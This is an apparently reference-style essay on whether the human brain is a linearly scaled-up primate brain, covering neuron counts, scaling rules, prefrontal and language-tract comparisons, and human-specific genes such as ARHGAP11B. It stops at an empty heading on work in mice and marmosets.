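# Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain? Neuron counts and human-specific features

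## What the neuron counts show

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, roughly three times as much as the brain of a gorilla or an orangutan. Researchers have long disputed whether it differs from theirs in much besides size. After counting the cells in the brains of many mammals, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brain is a linearly scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Other researchers, studying anatomy and DNA, keep finding features that seem specific to humans. These findings often don't conflict with hers because they concern different properties of the brain.

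Much of the confusion comes from the word "architecture", which can mean at least four things. It can mean the parts a brain has (its regions, layers and cell types), the proportions of those parts, or the connections between them. It can also mean the properties and timing of the cells and of the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), such as how large they grow and how fast they mature. A brain could keep the same parts while everything else changed. Cell counts are mostly evidence about proportions, and only about coarse ones.

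Some writers on artificial intelligence also use the idea that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) argues that simple neural networks become more capable when engineers enlarge them and train them on more data, with no new design. Evolution offers a precedent if enlargement alone produced the human gain in ability. But that would require the wiring to have stayed the same, in addition to a matching neuron count.

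### The older view

Textbooks long reported that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, the cells that support neurons. When Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent informally asked senior neuroscientists about these figures in 2007, most thought the matter was settled, but none could name an original source. Alain Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that estimates of the number of neurons ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before settling on 100 billion around 1991.

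Simple arithmetic rules out the figure of ten glia per neuron. Glia outnumber neurons by less than two to one in the grey matter of the cortex, and neurons outnumber glia by at least 25 to one in the cerebellum. For the whole brain to average ten to one, the rest of it, which is less than a tenth of its mass, would need to hold nearly a trillion glia.

The same literature described the human brain as too large for its body. Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient, from 1973, divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass that a general curve predicts for its body mass. Humans score between 7 and 8 when the curve is fitted to all mammals, the highest value of any mammal, and above 3 when it is fitted only to monkeys and apes. This result suited researchers, who wanted a measure that ranked humans first even though elephants and whales have brains up to six times heavier than ours.

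All of this depended on the assumption that a gram of brain contains about the same number of neurons in every mammal, which nobody had been able to check.

### How the count works

Researchers used to count neurons by stereology, a family of methods that involve slicing the brain, counting the cells in a sample of thin sections and multiplying up by volume. Neurons are packed far more densely in some places than in others, so the result depends on good sampling. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Lent published the isotropic fractionator, a method that removes this unevenness by turning the tissue into a uniform soup.

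Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into its main divisions and weigh the pieces. They grind each piece in a glass homogenizer with a detergent. According to *All brains are made of this*, the detergent bursts the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the membranes of the nuclei whole. This produces a liquid full of loose nuclei, in effect one for each cell. A fluorescent dye that binds to DNA makes them visible. The researchers record the volume of the liquid, shake it until the nuclei spread evenly (hence "isotropic"), and count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope. They multiply the average number per millilitre by the total volume to get the number of cells.

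That total includes other cells as well as neurons. To count the neurons separately, the researchers leave another sample overnight with a labelled antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons. They then examine at least 500 nuclei and note what fraction carry the label. If a piece of tissue holds 200 million nuclei and 30% are labelled, it contains 60 million neurons, and the other 140 million cells are glia and the cells of blood vessels.

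Some kinds of neuron do not make NeuN, so the marker misses them. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* gives mitral cells and Purkinje cells as examples, but treats the loss as negligible in totals for whole structures. Comparison with stereology, the older method, is fairly reassuring. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* used it on four Danish brains and judged the fractionator's human totals to be within the normal range. Because the fractionator breaks the tissue down, nobody can tell afterward which layer of cortex a neuron came from or what it was connected to.

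### The scaling rules

With counts from enough species, the group could fit scaling rules, which are power laws that relate one quantity to another across species. For brain mass *M* and number of neurons *N*, the rule is *M* = *c* × *N*^*b*. When the number of neurons doubles, mass also doubles if the exponent *b* is 1, and more than doubles if *b* is larger than 1.

Brain mass scales as a power of neuron count, with an exponent of 1.550 in rodents and 1.056 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons of another is therefore about 35 times heavier (10^1.550), while a primate brain with ten times the neurons is only about 11 times heavier. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kg, compared with the 9 kg Herculano-Houzel gives for the largest known brain.

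The likely reason is the size of the neurons. Non-neuronal cells are about equally dense in brains of all sizes, but in rodents neuron density falls as the brain grows, which implies that each neuron, including its branches, is larger. This happens much less in primates. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, extended the comparison to 41 species and found an exponent for the cortex of 1.688 across non-primates and 1.087 in primates. For example, the capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75 g brain, while the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52 g brain.

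Herculano-Houzel left human data out of the 2009 primate rule. This makes comparing humans with the rule a fair test, because including them would have pulled the fitted curve towards the human values. It also makes the human prediction a long extrapolation, because no other living primate has a brain much more than a third as heavy as a human's, and for the great apes the group had so far examined only cerebella.

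### Prediction against observation

Azevedo and colleagues (2009), a team that included Herculano-Houzel and Lent, then used the fractionator on the brains of four men who died aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. Herculano-Houzel's review compares the four brains' averages with each rule's predictions for a 1.5 kg brain. "Cerebral cortex" here includes the white matter beneath the folded outer sheet.

| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brain |
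|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Other cells, whole brain | 46 billion | 112 billion | 85 billion |
| Mass of cerebral cortex | 1,154 g | 1,412 g | 1,233 g |
| Neurons, cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons, cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain's total neuron count is close to the prediction, at 92% of the expected number. But the cortex has 9 billion fewer neurons than the rule predicts, a shortfall of more than a third, and the cerebellum has 8 billion more. These two errors nearly cancel, so the total makes the rule look more accurate than it is for either region.

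The human cortex is lighter than predicted, which explains only part of the shortfall. By this reference's own calculation, applying the review's exponent for the primate cortex, 1.077, to the observed mass of 1,233 g gives about 22 billion neurons, still well above the observed 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel concludes in the same review that the cortex has just as many neurons as expected for its size, which is hard to reconcile with her table.

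There are reasons for caution here too, because the predictions are rough and the observed figure for the cortex is unsettled. The predicted cortex and cerebellum together weigh 1,533 g, more than the 1,500 g given for the whole brain. The review's text also predicts 70 billion neurons for the cerebellum, while its table gives 61 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies of human cortical neurons with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. At 21 billion, the human cortex would be almost on the primate line for its mass, but at 10.2 billion it would have less than half the predicted number.

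The human cortex holds only 19% of the brain's neurons, although it makes up 82% of the brain's mass. The counts overturned the common inference that this large share of mass sets humans apart. In 15 of the 18 species that the group had counted by 2009, the cortex held between 13% and 28% of the neurons, whatever its share of the mass. A structure's proportional size, or share of brain mass, is therefore a poor guide to its share of the neurons. Its relative size is how far it departs from the size a scaling rule predicts, and by that measure the human cortex is, if anything, a little small.

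### How firm is 86 billion?

The mean of 86.1 billion neurons comes from only four men's brains. Goriely worked back from the published mean and range to the individual values (about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion) and used them to estimate the average for men in general. The standard 95% confidence interval is the sample mean plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of brains and *t* is a factor that is larger for smaller samples. With an *s* of 8.1 billion and a *t* of 3.182 for four brains, the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion.

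A second set of counts, made by Lent's group four years after the first study with the same technique, makes the problem worse. Five women aged 71 to 84 with no cognitive impairment had a mean of 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion that barely touches the first study's. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 g against 1,509 g, and scaling in proportion to mass would raise their mean to about 79 billion. But among the five women, the lightest brain, at 1,014 g, had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest, at 1,403 g, had 63 billion, so neuron number did not rise with mass. Goriely also considers sex, age and unnoticed differences in laboratory practice, and finds none of them a satisfying explanation.

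Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the number. In response to criticism of sample size and method, he stresses that post-mortem work on human brains is difficult and that a good count depends heavily on markers that are both specific and universal. He too recommends caution in using the estimates. The difficulty of the work explains why the samples are small, but it does not narrow the interval.

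Applying both rules to the women's brains gives a more useful test of the scaling claim. Starting from the 2009 predictions for 1,500 g, the primate rule gives 93 × (1291/1500)^(1/1.056), or about 81 billion neurons, and the rodent rule gives 12 × (1291/1500)^(1/1.550), or about 11 billion. (Both figures are this reference's own calculation.) The observed 67 billion is six times the rodent figure and about a sixth below the primate figure, and 81 billion lies outside Goriely's interval for these women. The contrast with rodents therefore clearly holds despite the dispute, but the fit to the primate rule looks less secure than the well-known match between the predicted 93 billion and the observed 86 billion suggests.

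The gap between the predicted and counted neurons depends on the equation used, though. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give a newer primate equation with an exponent of 1.130. The same sort of calculation with that equation predicts about 70 billion neurons for the women's brains, which is close to the count. However, the equation appears to include the human data, so its prediction is not independent. A rule that holds across species may also fail within a single species. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying the primate rule to differences between people, and *When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports that among 19 male mice of the same age, larger brains did not have more neurons.

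### Brain size and body size

The neuron counts do not address the older observation that humans have very large brains for their bodies. Across the monkeys, lemurs and other primates sampled by Herculano-Houzel's group, brain mass rises roughly in line with body mass, and the human brain is only 10% away from that trend. It makes up about 2% of body mass, which is ordinary for a smaller primate. Gorillas and orangutans depart from the trend, and Herculano-Houzel suggests that this is because their bodies are unusually large, not because their brains are unusually small. She also doubts that the encephalization quotient measures anything useful about ability, because capuchins score much higher on it than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests.

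Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, dispute the 10% figure. They object that the calculation treats species as independent data points, although close relatives resemble each other through shared ancestry. They also object that humans were included in the data used to fit the line they were compared with. Because humans lie at the extreme end of the data, they pull the line towards themselves and shrink their own deviation. Using a method that accounts for the family tree, and including fossil species, Miller and colleagues found a distinct shift in how brain size relates to body size when the human lineage split from other primates, and another when humans and Neanderthals split from their relatives. The objection looks sound on this point, and the human brain is unusually large for the human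 body. Miller and colleagues do agree with Herculano-Houzel that the human neocortex, the six-layered sheet that forms most of the cortex, is not exceptionally large relative to the rest of the brain.

In *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, Lancaster (2024) accepts that the human brain has a typical number of neurons for its size, but argues that the size itself sets it apart, and that it comes with a rather small body. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, a difference of roughly 8 billion. The fetal cortex produces its neurons over about 112 days, so the difference averages almost 3 million extra neurons an hour. Something in human development had to change to produce them, but scaling up doesn't explain what. The change could be more dividing cells, a longer period of division or both, and genes that raise the number of neurons are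 natural candidates.

Lancaster and Herculano-Houzel disagree less than it seems, because they ask different questions. Herculano-Houzel asks whether the human brain has the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its mass. Lancaster asks how a primate of our build evolved such a large brain. Someone could answer "yes" to the first question and still find the second more interesting.

### Do humans have the most cortical neurons?

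In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain has remarkable cognitive abilities simply because of its large absolute number of neurons. Whales are a serious test of this explanation. Stereological studies had estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, close to the human 16 billion, and that the pilot whale has more than 37 billion. If the number of cortical neurons determines cognitive ability, pilot whales should be highly intelligent.

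Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, with Herculano-Houzel as senior author, used the fractionator to count neurons in the right half of one minke whale's brain, with the cortex cut into 148 blocks, and doubled the results. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the older figure. For a cortex of that mass, the non-primate rule predicts 3.4 billion and the primate rule 35.9 billion. The whole brain weighed 2,684 g, far more than a human brain, and 94% of its 57 billion neurons were in the cerebellum.

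The minke count comes from one animal, but a fourfold gap is hard to attribute to individual variation, and it suggests that one of the two methods is badly wrong on whale cortex. The team blames stereology, and had earlier suspected that it sampled too little of the tissue. The result does not quite settle which species has the most cortical neurons. Even the old minke figure was below the human one. The species that would overtake humans is the pilot whale, and the team's figure of about 3 billion for it is a prediction from the scaling rule for hoofed relatives of whales. The minke count makes that prediction much more believable, though a pilot whale count would be better evidence.

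### Inside the large divisions

Even a perfect neuron count would not measure a brain's "architecture" in most senses of the word. The connections between neurons could change thoroughly without changing any number in the table above. Neuronal density gives an estimate of average neuron size, but as Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas point out, it cannot show whether a neuron is larger because of its cell body, its input branches or its long output fibre.

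Herculano-Houzel wrote that the 2009 counts covered only large divisions of the brain, such as the entire cerebral cortex, or the brainstem, diencephalon and basal ganglia taken together. Counts for separate areas of the cortex, which would show what share of its neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, were still under way. She also wrote that a total neuron count that fits a scaled-up primate brain did not diminish the role that particular arrangements might play in human cognition. The candidates she named included changes in the relative size of cortical areas, in the white matter of the prefrontal cortex and in parts of the cerebellum.

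## Prefrontal cortex and language connections

In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016) reported that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, so its prefrontal region has roughly 1.3 billion. The team, which Herculano-Houzel directed, concluded that this absolute number is the most distinctive feature of the human prefrontal cortex.

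According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, the other species were two macaques, a baboon, a marmoset, a capuchin, an owl monkey and a galago (a small African primate). None of them is an ape, so the study cannot show whether humans differ from chimpanzees.

"Prefrontal" meant all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, had already applied this boundary to the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman. They cut the cortex from front to back into 101 slices, each 2 mm thick, treated the first 17 as prefrontal, and counted the cells with the fractionator. The corpus callosum is easy to find, so the same boundary is easy to use in other species. But it is an approximation, and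 much of the later argument is about what it leaves out.

### Where the region ends

Neuroscientists have no agreed definition of the prefrontal cortex. Levy (2023) reviews the proposed definitions in *The prefrontal cortex*. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, working from microscopy, defined it as the part of the frontal cortex whose fourth layer is densely packed with small, grain-like cells. This excludes some areas above the eyes and on the inner face of the hemisphere that most researchers would include. Another definition includes all areas that receive input from one nucleus of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, but that nucleus also sends fibres to the parietal and temporal lobes.

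In *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) measured prefrontal cortex in MRI scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. For all three species, they drew a narrow boundary around the areas with a visible fourth layer. For humans and macaques, they also drew a wider boundary that added areas without that layer that serve thought more than movement. They didn't draw the wider boundary for chimpanzees because too little is known about what each area does in that species.

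| Prefrontal share of the total | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter, in front of the corpus callosum | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Grey matter, narrower boundary | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Grey matter, wider boundary | 26% | – | 14% |
| White matter, in front of the corpus callosum | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The choice of boundary matters a great deal for the comparison with chimpanzees. With the shortcut, the prefrontal share of grey matter is barely larger in humans than in chimpanzees, while with the narrower boundary it is 1.2 times as large. The choice matters less for macaques. The human share is 1.5 times the macaque share with the shortcut, 1.6 times with the narrower boundary and 1.9 times with the wider one. For white matter, the human share is 1.7 times the chimpanzee share and 2.4 times the macaque share. Both white matter figures rely on the shortcut, because only that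 boundary marks off a clear block of white matter.

All of these ratios compare shares rather than absolute volumes. In absolute volume, with the narrower boundary, human prefrontal grey matter is 4.5 times as large as the chimpanzee's and about 24 times as large as the macaque's. Reviews sometimes confuse the two measures. For example, *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* (Zhang, Song and Tan, 2026) gives 1.2 and 1.9 as ratios of volume, which would make the human prefrontal cortex hardly bigger than a chimpanzee's.

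### Neurons or volume

Some of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. Gabi's team measured volumes as well as counting cells, and Donahue and colleagues compared the human results with the average for the two macaques. The prefrontal region held 10% of the grey matter volume in humans and 7.6% in macaques, but 8% and 7.35% of the neurons. The human share was therefore about a third larger than the macaque share by volume, but less than a tenth larger by neuron count. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same mismatch within their single human hemisphere, where the prefrontal slices held 10.0% of the grey matter by mass but only 7.6% of the neurons.

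The human prefrontal cortex could have gained volume without gaining a larger share of neurons, because its neurons are more spread out. Donahue and colleagues suspect that extra synapses and the branches that carry them fill part of the space between neurons. The choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Even when both use the same nominal boundary and measure grey matter volume, the human share is 10% in one and 15% in the other. Gabi's team had one brain per species, so an unusual specimen could have shifted any of their figures.

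### A larger share without a broken rule

In *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, Barton and Montgomery (2019) replied to Donahue's team that nobody disputes the human prefrontal cortex's larger share. They argued that a larger share (proportional size) does little to show whether the region is larger than a scaling rule predicts (relative size).

The prefrontal cortex can make up a larger share of the cortex in a larger-brained species even when all primates follow the same scaling rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the size of the prefrontal cortex is proportional to the size of the rest of the cortex raised to the power 1.2, and that a small species has 10 units of prefrontal cortex and 90 units of other cortex. In a species with ten times as much other cortex, or 900 units, the prefrontal cortex is 10^1.2 times larger, or about 158 units. Its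 share of the cortex is therefore about 15%, compared with 10% in the small species.

The real prefrontal cortex does seem to follow a steep rule of this kind. Donahue and colleagues found that it scales with total cortical grey matter with an exponent of 1.18, though they say that three species are too few to test whether humans depart from the rule. Their averages allow a rough check that they did not make. A line through the macaque and chimpanzee values, extended to a cortex of human size, predicts about 119 cm³ of prefrontal grey matter within the narrower boundary, and the humans averaged 105 cm³. Two points are too few for a reliable line, but this check gives no sign that humans have more prefrontal grey matter than the trend predicts.

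Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, used data from more species and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared two descriptions of the data. The first is a single steep line through all monkeys and apes, including humans. The second is three less steep lines, each with an exponent of 1, with the lowest for most primates, a higher one for great apes and the highest for humans. The second description fitted significantly better after they accounted for how the species are related. If that description is right, the prefrontal cortex jumped in size in the ancestors of great apes, about 15 to 19 million years ago, and later grew further in humans.

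A steep, steady increase in prefrontal size is hard to distinguish from a series of jumps when few species have large brains. Brodmann's data set, one of the two that Smaers and colleagues used, covers nine species, and the chimpanzee is its only great ape.

The result also depends on the baseline. Smaers and colleagues mainly compared the prefrontal cortex with particular areas, such as the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They argue that this comparison is the meaningful one because the prefrontal cortex works on information from the sensory areas. But the primary visual cortex grows slowly as brains enlarge. In Donahue's scans, it is only 1.9 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, so the prefrontal cortex would look large beside it even if it had only kept pace with the rest of the cortex. When Smaers and colleagues used the rest of the cortex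 as the baseline, the result for grey matter in their own data set just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.061), while the result from Brodmann's data was still clearly significant (*p* = 0.007). They add that their own data set understates the human prefrontal cortex by design.

The evidence for a human departure is stronger for white matter. In the data set from Smaers's group, the human excess was significant even relative to the rest of the cortex (*p* = 0.027). The rough check on Donahue's averages points the same way, since the line through macaques and chimpanzees predicts about 41 cm³ of prefrontal white matter and the humans had 52 cm³. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, had also found a human excess in white matter but no significant excess in grey matter across 11 primate species.

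Barton and Montgomery suggest that larger brains may need more prefrontal white matter to keep communication between distant regions equally fast. That would explain a steep increase in white matter with brain size better than it would explain why one species has more than the trend predicts. Gabi and colleagues found that the volume of human prefrontal white matter matches the number of cells in it. This shows that the tissue has an ordinary composition, but not whether there is an unusual amount of it.

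### Beyond the frontal lobe

Some regions outside the frontal lobe also make up a larger share of the brain in humans. Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025), in *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, divided the brains of 10 humans, 10 chimpanzees and 10 Japanese macaques into 39 matching regions. The upper part of the frontal lobe makes up 3.4% of brain volume in chimpanzees and 5.7% in humans. The share of the middle part of the temporal lobe is larger in humans by almost the same proportion, at 3.9% compared with 2.4%. The share of the frontal region above the eyes is smaller, at 2.3% in humans and 2.8% in chimpanzees. Amano and colleagues compared shares of the whole brain without a scaling rule, so Barton and Montgomery's objection applies to all of these figures. The figures do show that "the prefrontal cortex expanded" is too coarse a description, since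 one part of it has a smaller share in humans while areas far from it have a larger one. Part of the cerebellum may also have expanded. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (Raia and Melchionna, 2026) describes a comparison of 51 primate species in which a cerebellar lobule linked to the prefrontal cortex expanded in apes and again in humans.

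Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe important for speech, is another example of uneven growth. It consists of Brodmann areas 44 and 45. A review by Zhang and colleagues reports that the left area 44 is 6.6 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and area 45 is 6.0 times as large. The grey matter of the whole cortex is 3.8 times as large in Donahue's scans. However, a later study removed the difference in overall size by mapping both species onto a standard surface. On that surface, the left area 44 was 1.42 times as large in humans, but area 45 was only 1.02 times as large. The evidence for extra growth is therefore reasonably good for area 44 and shaky for area 45.

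Brodmann found no counterpart of area 45 in other primates, but later anatomists have identified both area 44 and area 45 in macaques, around a groove in the frontal lobe. The areas seem to have different roles in monkeys and people. Damage to this part of the frontal cortex has little effect on a monkey's calls, but it can cause severe speech problems in people. Even in people, the areas themselves may matter less than their connections. The arcuate fascicle, a white matter tract central to language, arches from the frontal lobe back and down into the temporal lobe. In a study of 134 stroke survivors that Zhang and colleagues describe, damage to the front of this tract predicted lasting speech problems better than damage to area 44 or 45 did.

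### Comparing connections across species

*Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) compared the connections of the whole cortex in 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques. The study used diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water in tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can estimate the fibres' paths.

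The team began with 18 tracts that anatomists can recognise in all three species. They used the same landmarks to mark out the main body of each tract in every brain, then let the software find where the fibres ended in the cortex. The species share the main bodies of the tracts, so the comparison tests for differences in where the fibres end.

Next they described each point on the surface of the cortex by how strongly it connects to each of the 18 tracts. One point might connect mostly through the arcuate fascicle and a little through two others. Because all three species have the same tracts, a point's connection profile in humans can be compared with one in chimpanzees, even though the brains differ in size and folding.

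For each human point, they then searched the entire cortex of the other species for the point with the most similar profile. They scored similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. In its basic form, it is the sum over all tracts of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the human value and *q* is the value in the other species. It is zero when the profiles are identical. In an invented example with only two tracts, a human point has 60% of its connections through the first and 40% through the second. A chimpanzee point with an even split would score 0.02 against it, and one with 10% through the first and 90% through the second would score 0.75.

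The search ignores location, so the best match for a human point in the temporal lobe may be anywhere in the chimpanzee cortex. A high score for the best match therefore means that no part of the chimpanzee cortex has a similar mix of connections. As a check, the team also compared the human points with the regions that anatomists consider their most likely counterparts, and the main differences remained.

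### What differs in humans

The largest difference was in the middle temporal gyrus, a ridge along the side of the temporal lobe. This gyrus is part of the region whose share had grown in Amano's comparison. The arcuate fascicle connects strongly to it in humans, but even the best-matching points in chimpanzees and macaques had little or no such connection.

The temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, also differed, most clearly on the right. This difference came from another tract, the inferior longitudinal fascicle, which is part of the visual pathway and reaches the junction strongly only in humans. In the dorsal frontal cortex, towards the top of the frontal lobe, humans had much stronger connections through a branch of the superior longitudinal fascicle, which links the frontal and parietal lobes.

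Bryant and colleagues used a database of brain imaging experiments to see which tasks tend to activate these regions. The left middle temporal gyrus was associated with language and the right one with emotion. The right temporoparietal junction was associated with social cognition, and the dorsal frontal areas with working memory and reasoning. The arcuate fascicle extends further in both human hemispheres, so language probably doesn't fully explain the change.

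The pattern was more gradual near Broca's area. The arcuate fascicle reaches the lower frontal cortex strongly in humans, somewhat in chimpanzees and hardly at all in macaques. Bryant and colleagues infer that the tract first extended further into the frontal lobe in the ancestors of apes, and later spread into the middle temporal cortex in the human lineage alone. They take this as evidence against theories that put the prefrontal cortex at the centre of human uniqueness.

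The two steps describe the arcuate fascicle well but work less well as a general claim that frontal change came first, because the dorsal frontal difference is also absent in chimpanzees and so presumably arose late. That difference may or may not count as prefrontal, depending on where the boundary is drawn, because it overlaps the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements and which Donahue's team excluded from the prefrontal cortex.

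### How far to trust the tracts

The team used software to infer the paths of these fibres from the movement of water, without seeing the fibres directly. The results also depend on the landmarks the team chose for each tract. All the chimpanzees were female, and all the animals and people were young adults. The chimpanzee scans were coarser than the human ones (1.8 mm against 1.25 mm), which could make a weak connection look absent.

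Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study of wild and captive chimpanzees that did find arcuate fibres running to the middle temporal gyrus. This suggests that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is one of degree, though it is very large. In humans, the tract's connection to that gyrus was 6.3 times as strong as its connection to the superior temporal gyrus just above. In chimpanzees, the connection to the superior temporal gyrus was the stronger one, by a factor of 14.3.

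As with size, this comparison of three species cannot rule out that any primate with a brain as large as ours would have similar wiring, because macaques and chimpanzees differ in brain size as well as in how closely they are related to us. Smaers and colleagues mention that an area that has grown very large may send fibres to targets it does not normally reach, and that these may displace older connections. Scaling alone could change the wiring in this way.

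Whatever the cause, the arcuate fascicle's extension into additional areas is a change in connections, not a new part. The tract exists in all three species and follows a corresponding course, and chimpanzees also have a middle temporal cortex. Humans have a strong direct route between areas that in chimpanzees communicate mostly by other paths, which can change what those areas do without adding a new area. However, Bryant and colleagues included only tracts that all three species share, so their comparison could not have revealed a tract unique to humans.

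## Duplicated genes that change cell numbers and synapses

Most cells in the human cortex, like most of its tracts, are modified versions of those in other primates. According to Lancaster, the human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes, with the same types of cell in about the same proportions. Researchers have proposed several neuron types that only humans might have, but they have not confirmed any. Von Economo neurons, for example, also exist in other mammals. Researchers have compared the rosehip neuron, an inhibitory cell, only with mouse tissue, so they do not yet know whether it is unique to humans. One comparison of prefrontal tissue did find a non-neuronal cell type only in humans, a subtype of microglia, the brain's immune cells.

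Lancaster cites a comparison in which human neurons had longer and more branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area examined. She also reports four times as many spines (small outgrowths on dendrites that receive synapses) per neuron. Combining this figure with the doubled number of neurons, she estimates that the human cortex has about 14 trillion extra synapses.

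The total of 14 trillion extra synapses looks shaky. Suppose that apes have 8 billion cortical neurons with *s* spines each, and humans have 16 billion with 4*s* each. Humans would then have 56 billion × *s* more spines, so a difference of 14 trillion would mean only 250 spines on an ape neuron and 1,000 on a human one. Common estimates for human cortical neurons are several thousand synapses each, so the spine counts probably covered only part of each cell. The direction of the difference seems more reliable than its size.

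A thicker cortex could explain why human neurons have longer dendrites than mouse neurons, but it can't explain why human prefrontal neurons also have more branch points than those of macaques and marmosets. The cortex is about 1.2 mm thick in mice and more than 2.5 mm thick in humans, according to the review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*. In both species, most pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells, send a dendrite up to the outermost layer, so the human ones have further to go. Thickness doesn't explain the difference from chimpanzees either, since the cortex is about equally thick in humans and other apes, according to Lancaster.

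Human neurons also mature slowly. In *Species-specific maturation profiles of human, chimpanzee and bonobo neural cells*, researchers grafted young cells from two human and two chimpanzee cell lines into the brains of young mice and followed the neurons for 19 weeks. Lancaster reports that in such transplant comparisons, human dendrites grow more slowly at first but end up more complex, and human neurons take longer to develop mature electrical activity. Both species' cells grew in the same surroundings, so the slower pace probably comes from the cells themselves.

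### How an incomplete copy gains an effect

Some of these differences may come from human-specific gene duplications, extra copies of genes that arose after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Saccone, Brancato and colleagues (2025), in *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*, explain that such copies can evolve quickly because one copy keeps doing the original job, so the other can accumulate mutations without harming the organism. Often the spare copy stops working, and Lancaster notes that most duplicated stretches of the human genome produce no functional protein.

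An incomplete copy of a gene can gain an effect in at least two ways. A later mutation can give the shortened protein a new ending with a new function, as happened with *ARHGAP11B*. Or the shortened protein can attach to the full protein, or to the molecules the full protein works with, and block them, as happens with *SRGAP2C*.

### ARHGAP11B and the supply of progenitor cells

Progenitor cells in the fetal brain divide to produce cortical neurons. Apical progenitors line the fluid-filled cavity at the brain's centre. Some of their daughter cells move outward and become basal progenitors, which can divide further before producing neurons. The deep layers of the cortex form before the upper layers, so extra basal progenitors mainly add neurons to the upper layers.

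Marta Florio and colleagues looked for genes that might increase this supply. In *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (2015), they compared gene activity in progenitors from fetal mice and humans. They found 56 genes that have no mouse counterpart and are active mainly in radial glia, a major class of progenitor. Of these, *ARHGAP11B* was the most specific to radial glia.

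*Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models* (Heide and Huttner, 2020) describes how the gene arose. About 5 million years ago, part of the gene *ARHGAP11A* was duplicated in the human lineage, and the copy encodes only about the first quarter of the parent protein. Then a single DNA letter in the copy changed from C to G. Before a cell makes a protein, it cuts non-coding pieces out of the gene's RNA. The new letter created an extra cutting site, so the cell also removes 55 letters it would otherwise have kept. Cells read RNA three letters at a time, and 55 is not a multiple of three, so the cell reads everything after the cut differently. This gives the protein an ending of 47 amino acids that the parent protein lacks.

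The ending of the ARHGAP11B protein is essential for increasing the number of basal progenitors. Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, attribute the increase to the mutated gene, not the original copy. The protein acts in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, it increases the number of basal progenitors by shifting their metabolism towards the amino acid glutamine.

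### From mice to marmosets

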